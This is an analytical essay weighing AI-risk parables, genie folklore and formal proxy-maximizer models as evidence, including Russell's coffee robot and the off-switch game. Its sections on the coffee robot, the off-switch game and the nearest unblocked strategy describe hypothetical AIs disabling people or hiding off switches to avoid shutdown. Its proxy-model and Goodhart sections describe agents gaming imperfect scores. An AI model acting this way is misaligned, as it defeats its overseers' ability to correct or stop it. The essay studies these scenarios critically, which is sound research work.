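Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) quotes a parable in which gods compete through the species they have created. The hominid-god says it has nearly won. The others can't see how an animal without armour, claws or poison could win, and a bacteria-god says brains haven't been much of an advantage so far. People did reach the Moon, so the parable shows that an ability can become decisive after mattering little for a very long time. It doesn't show how often this happens, because its writers already knew which species had won. A whale-god that made the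 same boast about its animal's larger brain would have been wrong.

Ball (2025) noticed in *The end is nigh* that the sceptics in these stories mock a wiser, more alarmed character and then die horribly. This pattern makes scepticism look foolish without answering any sceptical argument.

The book handles this better in its stories about Mink, a chatbot built to maximize how much users engage with it. In the simplest version, which the authors call a toy example, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat and express delight. In another, it kills them and talks to artificial partners instead. In the other two, it seeks out strange strings of text that set off its engagement detector, or prefers angry partners to happy ones. The authors don't claim to know which disaster would happen, but they chose to make all four versions disasters and included none in which Mink settles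 for ordinary conversations with willing users.

The story of Sable depends on an invented technique that makes the AI much more intelligent when it runs on more chips. Alexander asked why the authors had introduced this, if not to "rig the game in their favor", and argued that if they thought such a technique was likely, they should have spent more time justifying it. Collier similarly complained in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the idea of AI jumping suddenly from subhuman to superhuman ability plays a major part in the story but gets only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump, and Collier disagreed. In either case, the jump in the story is not evidence that a real one will happen.

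*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes disclaimers that partly answer the charge that its stories distort judgement. The parable of the gods begins by saying that nothing like it ever happened, and the book presents Sable's takeover as only one example of what could happen. The book also makes arguments outside the stories. Its main comparison, like the one in MIRI's technical agenda, is with evolution and contraception. This may be a poor guide to AI training, but it isn't fictional evidence, because people do use contraception.

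Transformer's *Book Review* was harsh about the prose but found the parables "often effective at conveying the point", which is a reasonable use for them. But a disclaimer doesn't necessarily stop a story from affecting a reader's estimates, as with Carroll's students, who knew they had only imagined the election result, and Yudkowsky's filmgoers, who knew they had watched a film.

### What old stories can be evidence for

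A folktale may have no single author who could have rigged its ending, and many generations have thought it worth retelling. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) treats such tales as accumulated warnings about AI. Besides Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, it cites Tithonus, who receives immortality without youth, and the golem of Prague, which protects its community so relentlessly that people have to stop it. The essay says the same warning appears "in every culture, over thousands of years".

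Its examples don't support so broad a claim. They come from Greek myth, European and Jewish legend, and modern fiction in English, and not all of them are independent. Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, for instance, reworks a tale by the ancient writer Lucian, so the two don't count as separate discoveries.

Storytellers also favor stories in which something goes wrong. Even if magic wishes existed and nearly always turned out well, people would still tell stories about the exceptions, because a farmer who wishes for a good harvest and gets one makes a dull story. Folklore would contain many disastrous wishes whether or not wishes were dangerous, so their number is almost no evidence of how dangerous wishes are.

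The tellers of these tales knew a good deal about people, including rulers who gave careless orders and servants who followed them too literally. The age and spread of the tales are therefore weak evidence that people have long found it hard to say exactly what they want. This supports Raghavan and Schneier's argument that nobody has ever been able to specify human intentions in full. It doesn't support any claim about how a machine will fill the gaps in its instructions, since the tellers had never seen one do so. The essay also cites three AI incidents from 2026, whose value as evidence doesn't depend on the Midas story.

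Even the Midas story is weaker evidence than the essay suggests. Raghavan and Schneier write that Midas could not have listed every necessary restriction in advance, but a short list of what is allowed can sometimes make such restrictions unnecessary. A commenter on Schneier's website replied that Midas could have asked for only the rocks he touched to turn to gold.

Comparing AI to a genie also directs attention to the wording of requests. In *AIs are genies*, Brad Berens says of AI that grasping the unstated context of a request is "not yet among its skills", but by 2023 GPT-4 usually did what people meant. Berens would still prefer the genie to the usual image of AIs as monsters, which he urges readers to rethink. In 2007, Yudkowsky objected to journalists asking whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.*, since it might be like neither. The same objection applies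 to choosing between genies and monsters.

Raghavan and Schneier propose a "genie coefficient" that would measure how far an AI agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Unlike folklore, the results of such a test would be evidence about AI.

### "Wants", "goal" and "steering"

The complaint about psychological language applies to Mink but largely not to the Outcome Pump, because a formula describes everything the Pump does. Saying that Mink "prefers" artificial partners could mean only that training made it produce whatever raises an engagement score. But the story works only if Mink also keeps pursuing that score in situations unlike its training, and plans how to do so. The word "prefers" makes this extra assumption easy to miss, because people's preferences usually persist from one situation to the next.

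There is little direct evidence on how much such wording affects readers. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* found that describing a robot as following a logical, self-centred or other ground rule made no overall difference to how people judged its conduct in seven moral scenarios. But the study did not vary whether the description used mental terms.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* applies the complaint to the 2025 book, which defines intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. By that definition, anything intelligent is automatically an agent that acts on the world. The criticism is fair, since a definition can't show what engineers will build, and experiments can be better evidence. Miller (2025), in *Book Review*, had answered the book's parables with one of his own, about an adventurer who finds a sealed brass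 vessel. When he reposted the review, he added an experiment in which AI models gave positive judgements about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that such judgements would lead to "punishment". He concluded that the models were steering by expected consequences, which he called "not yet a goal". The models may have only imitated how people respond to threats, but the result still gives "steering" a measurable meaning.

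### The sceptics' comparisons

Sceptics use analogies too. A review in *Reason* points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps predicts journey times but can't drive a car. These examples show that prediction and control can be separate, but not that companies will keep them separate. The review itself says that companies now build agents from language models.

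Reason's other main comparison is with markets, which predict shortages, steer resources, and have brought prosperity instead of catastrophe. Markets exist, unlike genies, so people can check this comparison against a record. That record also includes the businesses that Arbital cites for sidestepping bans, so someone who mentions only the prosperity is selecting the outcome, just as the author of a parable does.

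Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared unsafe AI to cars without brakes. Manufacturers do fit brakes, which is a real reason to expect engineers to deal with obvious dangers. But they know what brakes have to do, drivers can test them at low speed, and nothing in a car searches for a way around them. The two sides dispute whether a powerful AI would search for ways around its safeguards. The car comparison assumes that it wouldn't, and the genie comparison assumes that it would. Manufacturers also sold cars without seat belts for decades, so the history of cars gives no assurance that safeguards will arrive in time.

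## What toy maximizers prove within their own assumptions

Toy models rest on assumptions, as the comparisons with cars and genies do, but a toy model's assumptions are written down, so a reader can change one, redo the calculation and see whether the disaster still happens. Philosophers of science call this check robustness analysis.

### Ten hours in a care home

Suppose a robot in a care home has 10 hours a day to divide between cleaning rooms (c hours) and looking after residents (s hours). Its score counts only the cleaning. The true value of the day is c × s, so a day spent only on cleaning is worth nothing.

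| Hours of cleaning (the score) | Hours of care | True value | True value if care stays at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

If the robot starts at 2 hours of cleaning, more cleaning at first raises both the score and true value, which climbs from 16 to 25 at 5 hours. Beyond that, each extra hour lowers true value because the lost care outweighs the added cleaning. True value is back to 16 at 8 hours and falls to 0 at 10 hours, where the score is highest. A maximizer still goes to 10, because the last hour of cleaning adds as much to the score as the first.

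Now suppose a nurse provides 8 hours of care whatever the robot does. True value becomes 8 × c, which is greatest at 10 hours of cleaning. The robot still maximizes a score that leaves out care, but the highest score now gives the best result. The disaster therefore happens only if the score leaves something out and that thing needs the same hours as the scored work.

### The general theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extended this kind of reasoning to any number of things people value. In its model, a state of the world has L attributes, and human utility rises whenever any one of them does. A constraint function measures the resources a state uses, and only states within the budget are possible. Increasing any attribute uses more resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the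 attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the score, so the state couldn't have been the highest-scoring one. This proof relies on everything people value drawing on one shared budget. The nurse's care doesn't draw on that budget, so the theorem doesn't apply to that version of the care home.

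Driving an attribute to its floor may do little harm if the floor is high, so the second theorem adds two conditions. One, called compactness, means roughly that continuing to change the world in any direction eventually either exhausts the available resources or pushes utility below any chosen level. The other is that some missing attribute has a low enough floor. If both hold, the robot eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, whichever incomplete proxy it has.

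Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. If the designers score only revenue plus engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. Utility is then 14.1, whereas an even split of 5 each would give 20. Whether users lose depends on the starting point. A feed that began with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being had a utility of 16, so it ends up worse. The loss is modest because none of the four falls below zero.

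Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness doesn't determine whether maximizing a proxy does harm. In his example, people value the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The proxy counts only happiness, and maximizing it gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. A society that started with 3 of each is worse off, since its utility was 6, while one that started with 2 of each gains slightly, from 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The floor on beauty limits the damage, as would a law requiring the robot to provide 4 hours of care a day. The robot would then clean for 6 hours and leave a true value of 24, up from 16.

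Compactness also excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, although a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes replacing it with Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The care home meets the condition because care starts at 8 hours and any day without care is worth 0.

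This version is clearer about where harm comes from, but Actual Balance assumes much of the conclusion, namely that losing the missing attribute would be a net loss. The theorem then predicts that a maximizer will remove that attribute. Neither lets us predict when this will happen, because the model doesn't include how fast the robot moves. As in the care home, people may enjoy a long period of improvement first.

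### Remedies within the model

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived requires the robot to leave every attribute missing from the proxy exactly as it found it. Any rise in a suitably chosen proxy is then a rise in utility. In the care home, this rule would hold care at 8 hours and leave only 2 for cleaning, so the robot could do neither harm nor good. When the proxy covers a single attribute, as here, the rule allows an improvement only if some resources are idle. When the proxy covers several attributes, the robot can also raise utility by moving resources between them.

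The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each point, people score the attributes that give the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the care-home example, a little more cleaning is worth four times as much as the same amount of extra care, so people should score cleaning. At 5 hours the two are worth the same, so people should then stop the robot or change its score. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. A robot that would destroy a great deal of care for a tiny gain in cleaning could do harm before anyone could intervene.

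The remedies work better in combination. If people repeatedly score the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the robot holds all the others fixed, the process reaches the best possible state, provided the shapes of the utility and constraint functions meet some further conditions.

Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. To know which attributes matter most at each moment, people would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and they use proxies because they can't measure all of this. He suggests the less demanding rule of letting the robot run until things start getting worse and then switching it off. People would still have to notice the decline, which is difficult if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes, and the robot would have to let them switch it off, which Russell's coffee robot would not do.

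### Scores that mention everything

Adding care to the score solves the problem only if care also has the right weight. If the robot's score is 2c + s, where c is hours of cleaning and s is hours of care, each hour moved from care to cleaning raises the score by 1, so the robot again cleans for 10 hours and produces a true value of 0.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved a general version of this result for worlds with limited resources. They considered scores that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people do. Maximizing such a score can reduce human value to a given level exactly when some state at that level is efficient, meaning that no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager is scored on both the number of meals served and customer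 satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible and satisfying nobody is efficient, and some score that rewards both aims ranks this option first.

A maximizer can choose the worst outcome even when its score is wrong about very few states. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. An agent's score may match the first three ratings but give the crash 1.0. A maximizer then crashes the trains, although its score is right about three settings out of four. In a world with continuous states, the faulty region can be arbitrarily small, because a narrow spike in the score at the worst state is enough to make the maximizer choose it.

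These results concern what is possible. Cross and colleagues call the spiked score "not particularly natural" and say they have not shown such scores to be likely. Estimating how likely they are would require knowing which wrong scores a training process tends to produce.

A different mistake is to reward a step on the way to a goal as if it were the goal. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give an example with three states. An agent waits a long time in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal worth M, and then returns to the common state. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps, M is 100, and the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state 5 points because it leads to the goal. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 105 points, or roughly 1 point per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the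 maximizer stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves the general result for cases where the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. If the wait in the example above were only 5 steps, a circuit would take 7 steps and earn 15 points per step, so the agent would keep pursuing the goal despite the faulty score. The error is equally large in both cases, but it does harm only when the real goal takes a long time to yield its reward.

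### How hard the agent optimizes

A robot that stopped after 6 hours of cleaning would leave the care home with a true value of 24. The true value would be 0 only if the robot maximized its score and had no other goal.

Wang and Huang (2026) relaxed the second of these requirements in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapted a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards tasks their employer can measure. In their version, the agent has a fixed budget of effort, and its choices depend partly on the score and partly on what the designers want. Extra effort on any one task brings diminishing returns. Wang and Huang proved that the agent never puts more effort into unscored tasks than the best allocation would, and that the overall result is always worse than under that allocation.

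The loss may be tiny, though. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two equally important tasks, the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, and the score covers only one. If the agent gives the score a weight of 10% and the designers' aims 90%, it spends about 5.5 hours on the scored task and loses about 0.1% of the achievable value. With the weights reversed, it spends 9.9 hours on the scored task and loses about 23%. The proof shows that some distortion is inevitable under these assumptions, but the amount depends on how far the agent shares the designers' aims.

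The kind of error in the score also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a score as the true value plus an error and examines how true value changes as an agent selects ever higher scores. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If value and error are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 3 and 1, about three-quarters of a very high score is real value. Selecting higher scores then keeps improving the results, a case the paper calls benign.

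The opposite happens in the second example, where huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve and tend to occur where true value is low. The highest-scoring options are then mostly those with the largest errors, and true value falls towards its minimum. One such error is a fault that shows a judge a perfect rescue while the mother burns. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes an intermediate case in which further optimization is useless but not harmful. Knowing only that an agent maximizes an imperfect score is therefore not enough to predict harm.

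Even without harmful errors, a score contains only so much information. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then adjust a language model to score well on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the average gain in a simplified version of this process:

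gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K measures how far the model's behaviour may move from where it started, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the behaviour move further can't raise the limit. More data raises it only slowly, and if p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by about 8%.

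In experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Curves of the predicted form fitted the results closely. The theorem shows that the benefit of optimization is limited, but not that too much optimization does harm. Aouad and colleagues support that claim with 2023 experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which true performance rose and then declined.

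Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reached a more alarming conclusion about an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed score over outcomes. To keep such an agent safe, the designers must put a minimum amount of information about their preferences into the score:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(v, q)

In this formula, a is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures the gap between v, the level of value that counts as safe, and q, roughly the expected value of maximizing an unrelated score. The requirement grows as a shrinks, because the designers must in effect list many safe outcomes in case most can't be reached.

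Marklund and colleagues suggest the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but the formula gives such figures only for extreme inputs. If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, less than many digital photographs contain. The formula gives only a lower limit, so the true requirement could be higher. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, even one that is almost identical. A second version groups similar outcomes but still treats the groups as unrelated. Real preferences have far more pattern, which a learning system can use.

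The same work includes a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the agent's default behaviours are better than others, there is a score that, when optimized to some limited degree, improves on the starting point, however little information designers can supply. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that degree.

### The full cauldron

Another way to limit an agent is to give it a goal that it can finish. In Arbital's version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the agent's score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so 4,000 buckets are no better than four. But the agent may still go too far. Suppose filling the cauldron once gives a 99.9% chance of success, since something might later spill the water. The agent could raise this to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. That would raise its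 expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999, so it builds the helpers.

The comparison contains no cost for building them. If the extra effort lowers the agent's score by k, the agent makes the effort only if

k < 0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009

Arbital's agent has a score that depends only on water, so k is zero and the conclusion follows. But a small penalty for each precaution changes the result. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 0.001, and each further precaution cuts it to a tenth of its previous value but lowers the score by 0.0001. The first precaution raises the chance of success by 0.0009, which outweighs the penalty. The second would raise it by only 0.00009, so the agent stops after one. With a penalty of 0.001, it wouldn't take even the first.

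Designers could add such a penalty, but it has to cover the right things. Flood damage counts against the plan only if the score includes it. In another Arbital example, a rule forbids moving more than 50 kg of material, and the agent gets around it by building a small helper that builds others. The agent could avoid a penalty on its own effort in the same way. A penalty on all the energy and water used in the building would be harder to avoid, unless the agent could interfere with the meters.

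The argument also works only if the most effective precaution is a harmful one. Leaving a spare bucket beside the cauldron might raise the chance of success as much as a flood would. Adding helpers might not raise that chance at all, because more helpers could mean more malfunctions.

Arbital calls this a satisficing goal, but the agent is still a maximizer, because it always acts to raise the probability further. A true satisficer would accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999, including both filling the cauldron once and flooding the room. Arbital suggests that an earlier stage of planning might favour the flood for an unrelated reason, such as needing less disk space, or that the agent might accept a plan to build a maximizer to do the job. Either could happen, so satisficing doesn't guarantee safety. But Arbital gives no reason to expect the flooding plan to need less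 disk space than the plan with four buckets.

### The assumptions that do the work

The models differ in detail, but the main route from an imperfect score to an extreme and harmful result runs through four assumptions:

- More of what the score counts must mean less of something else people value, usually because both need the same resources. The nurse's separate hours remove this conflict.
- The score must omit something important or give it the wrong weight, and losing that thing must outweigh whatever the higher score brings. If cleaning were worth far more than care, a robot that only cleaned might be an improvement.
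- The agent must optimize thoroughly, continuing even when the remaining gains are very small. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether systems that stop learning before people use them behave in this way.
- Side effects must be cheap by the agent's own score. Suppose neglected residents make so much mess that the measured cleanliness of the home is c × (1 + s). The robot's score then peaks at 5.5 hours of cleaning, where true value is 24.75, almost the best possible, even though nobody has told the robot that care matters.

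## The existence-proof defence and its limits

An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing one case of it. A toy maximizer doesn't have to resemble a real machine if it only has to refute the claim that something can't happen. For example, the claim that every prime number is odd is false because 2 is prime. But 2 is the only even prime, so a case can refute a general claim and still be extremely rare.

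Defenders of genie stories and toy maximizers often use them as existence proofs, to show that AI systems can seek loopholes. The defence holds as long as nobody concludes from this that AI systems probably will.

### From possible to catastrophic

Someone who worries about Russell's coffee robot, which resists shutdown because it can't fetch coffee when switched off, might be making any of five claims.

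| Claim | Applied to the coffee robot | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent in a model | A model free of contradictions contains a robot that disables people to protect its delivery | A calculation |
| Physically buildable | Engineers could build such a robot if they tried | A working machine, or a design that needs a realistic amount of computing power |
| Reachable by actual training | The methods companies use can produce one by accident | A trained system that behaves this way |
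| Likely by default | Those methods usually produce one unless someone takes special care | The rate across many trained systems |
| Catastrophic | Such robots would do enormous harm that people couldn't reverse | Evidence about the robots' abilities and people's defences |

A calculation can show whether the behaviour is consistent in a model, but any further claim needs facts about machines, training and people. The severity of a failure is also partly separate from its likelihood, since a common failure might only spill coffee and a rare one might kill everyone.

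Small doubts about each claim add up. Suppose it is certain that the behaviour is consistent in a model, and each of the other four claims has a 90% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then about 66%. If each of the four has a 50% chance, the total falls to about 6%.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses a six-premise argument to estimate the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith tried not to rely on models of agents that maximize a utility function, partly in response to critics of the earlier arguments. He first put the probability at about 5%, and later at more than 10%. Unlike a bare existence proof, his report gives readers specific probabilities they can dispute.

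### The coffee model

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, but AI systems never went through natural selection and had no need to develop one. They added that orangutans are intelligent but largely solitary, and that female Asian elephants cooperate without clear dominance hierarchies.

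*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument that followed after LeCun shared the article on Facebook. The first commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that worried researchers don't assume a survival instinct. They expect an AI to protect itself because survival and power help with almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. For example, an AI trying to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it making money.

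Russell then offered a toy model using a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices in which each action leads to new situations and rewards with fixed probabilities. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some chance, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell concluded that the best plan always includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no built-in hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

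The calculation is short. Let the reward for coffee be 1, let p be the chance that the person switches the robot off before it delivers, and let c be whatever it costs the robot to disable the person first. Assume that disabling the person removes the whole risk. Then:

expected score if the robot leaves the person alone = 1 − p

expected score if the robot disables the person = 1 − c

The robot disables the person when c, the penalty for doing so, is less than p. If p is 0.01, leaving the person alone scores 0.99 on average. If c is 0.001, disabling the person scores 0.999, so the robot does it. If c is 0.05, disabling the person scores only 0.95, so the robot leaves the person alone.

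Russell's "however small" is therefore true only if c is exactly 0. If c is positive, some risks are too small for the robot to act on. Even a short delay can make c positive. If the robot values coffee 1% less for each minute it has to wait, and the button takes a minute to reach, c is 0.01. The same objection applies to Russell's earlier, stronger claim in *Vanity Fair*, in a passage LeCun pasted into the thread, that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered".

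The model still refutes the view Russell was answering, that a machine has no reason to protect itself unless someone builds in a drive to survive. The robot has such a reason whenever c is less than p, not only when c = 0, so self-protective behaviour can have a source other than evolution.

The older view persists in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), which argues that people fear a machine that wants something, not one that only knows a lot, and asks whether a machine can want things. The coffee robot only has to choose the action with the highest expected score, which doesn't require anything a psychologist would call a desire. The model doesn't settle whether trained systems choose actions that way over periods long enough for shutdown to matter.

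### Certainty about the goal

Russell's robot is also certain that fetching the coffee is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can disable its off switch and a human who can press it. A robot that is certain of its reward has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational, but one that is uncertain about its reward and treats the human's choice as information can have an incentive to leave the switch alone.

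Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the person wants the coffee, so that delivering it is worth 1, and a 40% chance that the delivery would be a nuisance, worth −1. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it leaves the switch alone and the person always makes the right choice, the person stops every bad delivery and the expected value is 0.6. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, the expected value falls to 0.6 − e. The robot should therefore leave the switch alone as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time.

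If a robot is certain that the delivery is worth 1, its expected payoff is 1 if it disables the switch and 1 − e if it doesn't, where e is the chance of human error. Any chance of error is then a reason to disable the switch, provided that doing so doesn't itself reduce the payoff.

This model is also an existence proof, this time of a maximizer that keeps its off switch. It is no better than the coffee model as evidence about what companies will build, but it does identify an assumption that engineers could try to change without having to foresee every harmful thing the robot might do.

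### What the objections change

Bengio, who like LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks, asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point. LeCun gave five answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.
- Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
- A competent designer would include a way to add new terms later, as education and law do for people.
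- Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution. Unless the robot is all-powerful, he argued, people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If it is all-powerful, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

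Most of these objections raise c. If attacking the person carries a 5% chance that someone destroys the robot before it delivers the coffee, that alone makes c equal to 0.05, and the robot leaves the person alone when p is 0.01. Protective robots and physical weakness raise c in the same way. A safeguard term that subtracts points for harming someone raises c directly.

LeCun's first answer affects p instead. After the delivery, the robot has no reward left to protect. This limits the danger from a task that ends, but not from one that goes on indefinitely, such as making money.

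His third answer, the ability to add new terms later, is less straightforward. If people might change the robot's goal to fetching tea before it has delivered the coffee, that change would be as bad as a shutdown under its current score, so the possibility adds to p. The robot then also has reason to disable the means of correcting its goal, unless its designers have penalized interference or given it a reason to accept correction.

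A more capable robot may be better at avoiding retaliation or defeating its guards, so these deterrents may weaken as machines improve. A penalty in the score doesn't shrink with ability, but it works only if it covers the right actions.

Russell didn't discuss how large c might be. He asked whether 2 + 2 stops being 4 because the answer would change if one of the 2s were a 3. Pressing the button was the best solution in the model as he had defined it. Zador said a better comparison was finding X and Y such that X + Y = 4. He compared the killer robot to X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a solution but not "a particularly natural or likely or good" one.

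Russell was defending the model's validity and Zador was disputing its relevance, and each was right on his own question. Zador's comparison fits a richer model, closer to a real kitchen, in which there are many ways to protect the coffee. It doesn't fit Russell's original model, where pressing the button scores strictly higher than not pressing it.

Zador also suggested that killing all humans would be the best strategy in almost none of the possible scenarios. Russell's robot had disabled only one person, and it is much easier to construct a scenario where that is worthwhile. Without a way to estimate how often each scenario would arise, nobody can turn either intuition into a probability.

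### Other routes to the same end

Defenders also reply that raising the penalty for one action leaves the robot free to take another, as in the nearest unblocked strategy problem. With p at 0.01, a penalty of 0.05 for attacking the person deters the robot, but if the penalty for hiding the off switch is only 0.002, the robot hides it and scores 0.998. Zador's force field is another such action, and Russell objected that a robot nobody can switch off is also an outcome he wants to avoid.

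Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that commercial pressure pushes people to sell AI before it is safe enough. Bengio similarly summarized Russell's concern, saying that some gap between the objective and human values will always remain and that a powerful enough AI could exploit it, much as very powerful corporations often act legally but immorally.

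This makes it harder to dismiss the model by attaching a penalty to a single bad action. But the remaining ways to avoid shutdown aren't necessarily harmful. Suppose the robot can tell the person that coffee is on its way, at a penalty of 0.0001, and that this cuts the chance of a shutdown from 0.01 to 0.001. The robot then scores 0.9989, more than it would get by hiding the switch. It wouldn't also hide the switch, because the 0.002 penalty for doing so is greater than the remaining 0.001 risk. To predict harm, defenders have to add that the effective route with the smallest penalty is usually harmful, and the existence proof gives no support for that claim.

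### From the kitchen to Facebook

The debate then turned to existing systems. AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values. Russell answered that people do so all the time, because the standard way of building AI assumes a fixed, known objective. One of his examples was social media software that selects content to maximize clicks.

LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point. Facebook's platform wasn't especially intelligent, but it was very powerful because it reached billions of people. A competent company had still given it the wrong objective.

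The Facebook case is a better existence proof than the coffee robot. It uses a real product to refute LeCun's suggestion that only very stupid people would give a powerful system a bad objective. But the company also noticed the problem and changed the objective, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the software resisted. Russell acknowledged that Facebook had been able to reset the objective, but said that people couldn't switch the platform off because it operated inside a corporation whose own fixed objective was profit.

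LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". One counterexample is enough to refute this universal claim. Russell offered climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat and which nobody set out to create. He described fossil-fuel companies as profit maximizers that had anticipated global warming decades earlier and outmanoeuvred everyone else. The example refutes the claim if climate change is severe enough to count, but it doesn't show how often an AI project would go the same way.

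LeCun's most direct challenge to the model's relevance was that almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, and that engineers trained systems in advance to optimize an objective that the systems did not use when carrying out their tasks. Companies have since built AI agents that act much more independently. That weakens his first point but not his second, since an agent can act independently without using its training score.

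He also suggested that if AI became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, people could build equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another judges them. Bengio warned that such learned judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the image-producing network optimizes against it, that network ends up producing the same output over and over. Bengio's example, unlike the coffee model, is evidence about how trained systems behave, though it concerns a much narrower kind of system.

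By the end, LeCun thought everyone might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and correct bad effects as they appear. The participants still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, with a bad objective that people couldn't change. Bengio replied that as agents grow more powerful, they can exploit a bad objective more easily and do more damage with it, so people have less time to react.

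Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If so, an existence proof couldn't settle the matter for either side. The coffee model is compatible with a 0.1% chance of extinction, which would justify a great deal of precaution, and with a one-in-a-trillion chance, which might justify very little.

Some later versions of the argument do not address this difficulty. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) repeats the coffee example and concludes that "we can expect AI systems to act preemptively to preserve their own existence". That is a claim about what is likely by default, but the arithmetic shows only what happens when c is less than p.

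### The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer has a more limited purpose than its fame suggests. Yudkowsky notes in *Paperclip maximizer* that such an agent wouldn't change its own goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. It would also seek matter, energy and scientific knowledge, since these would help it make more.

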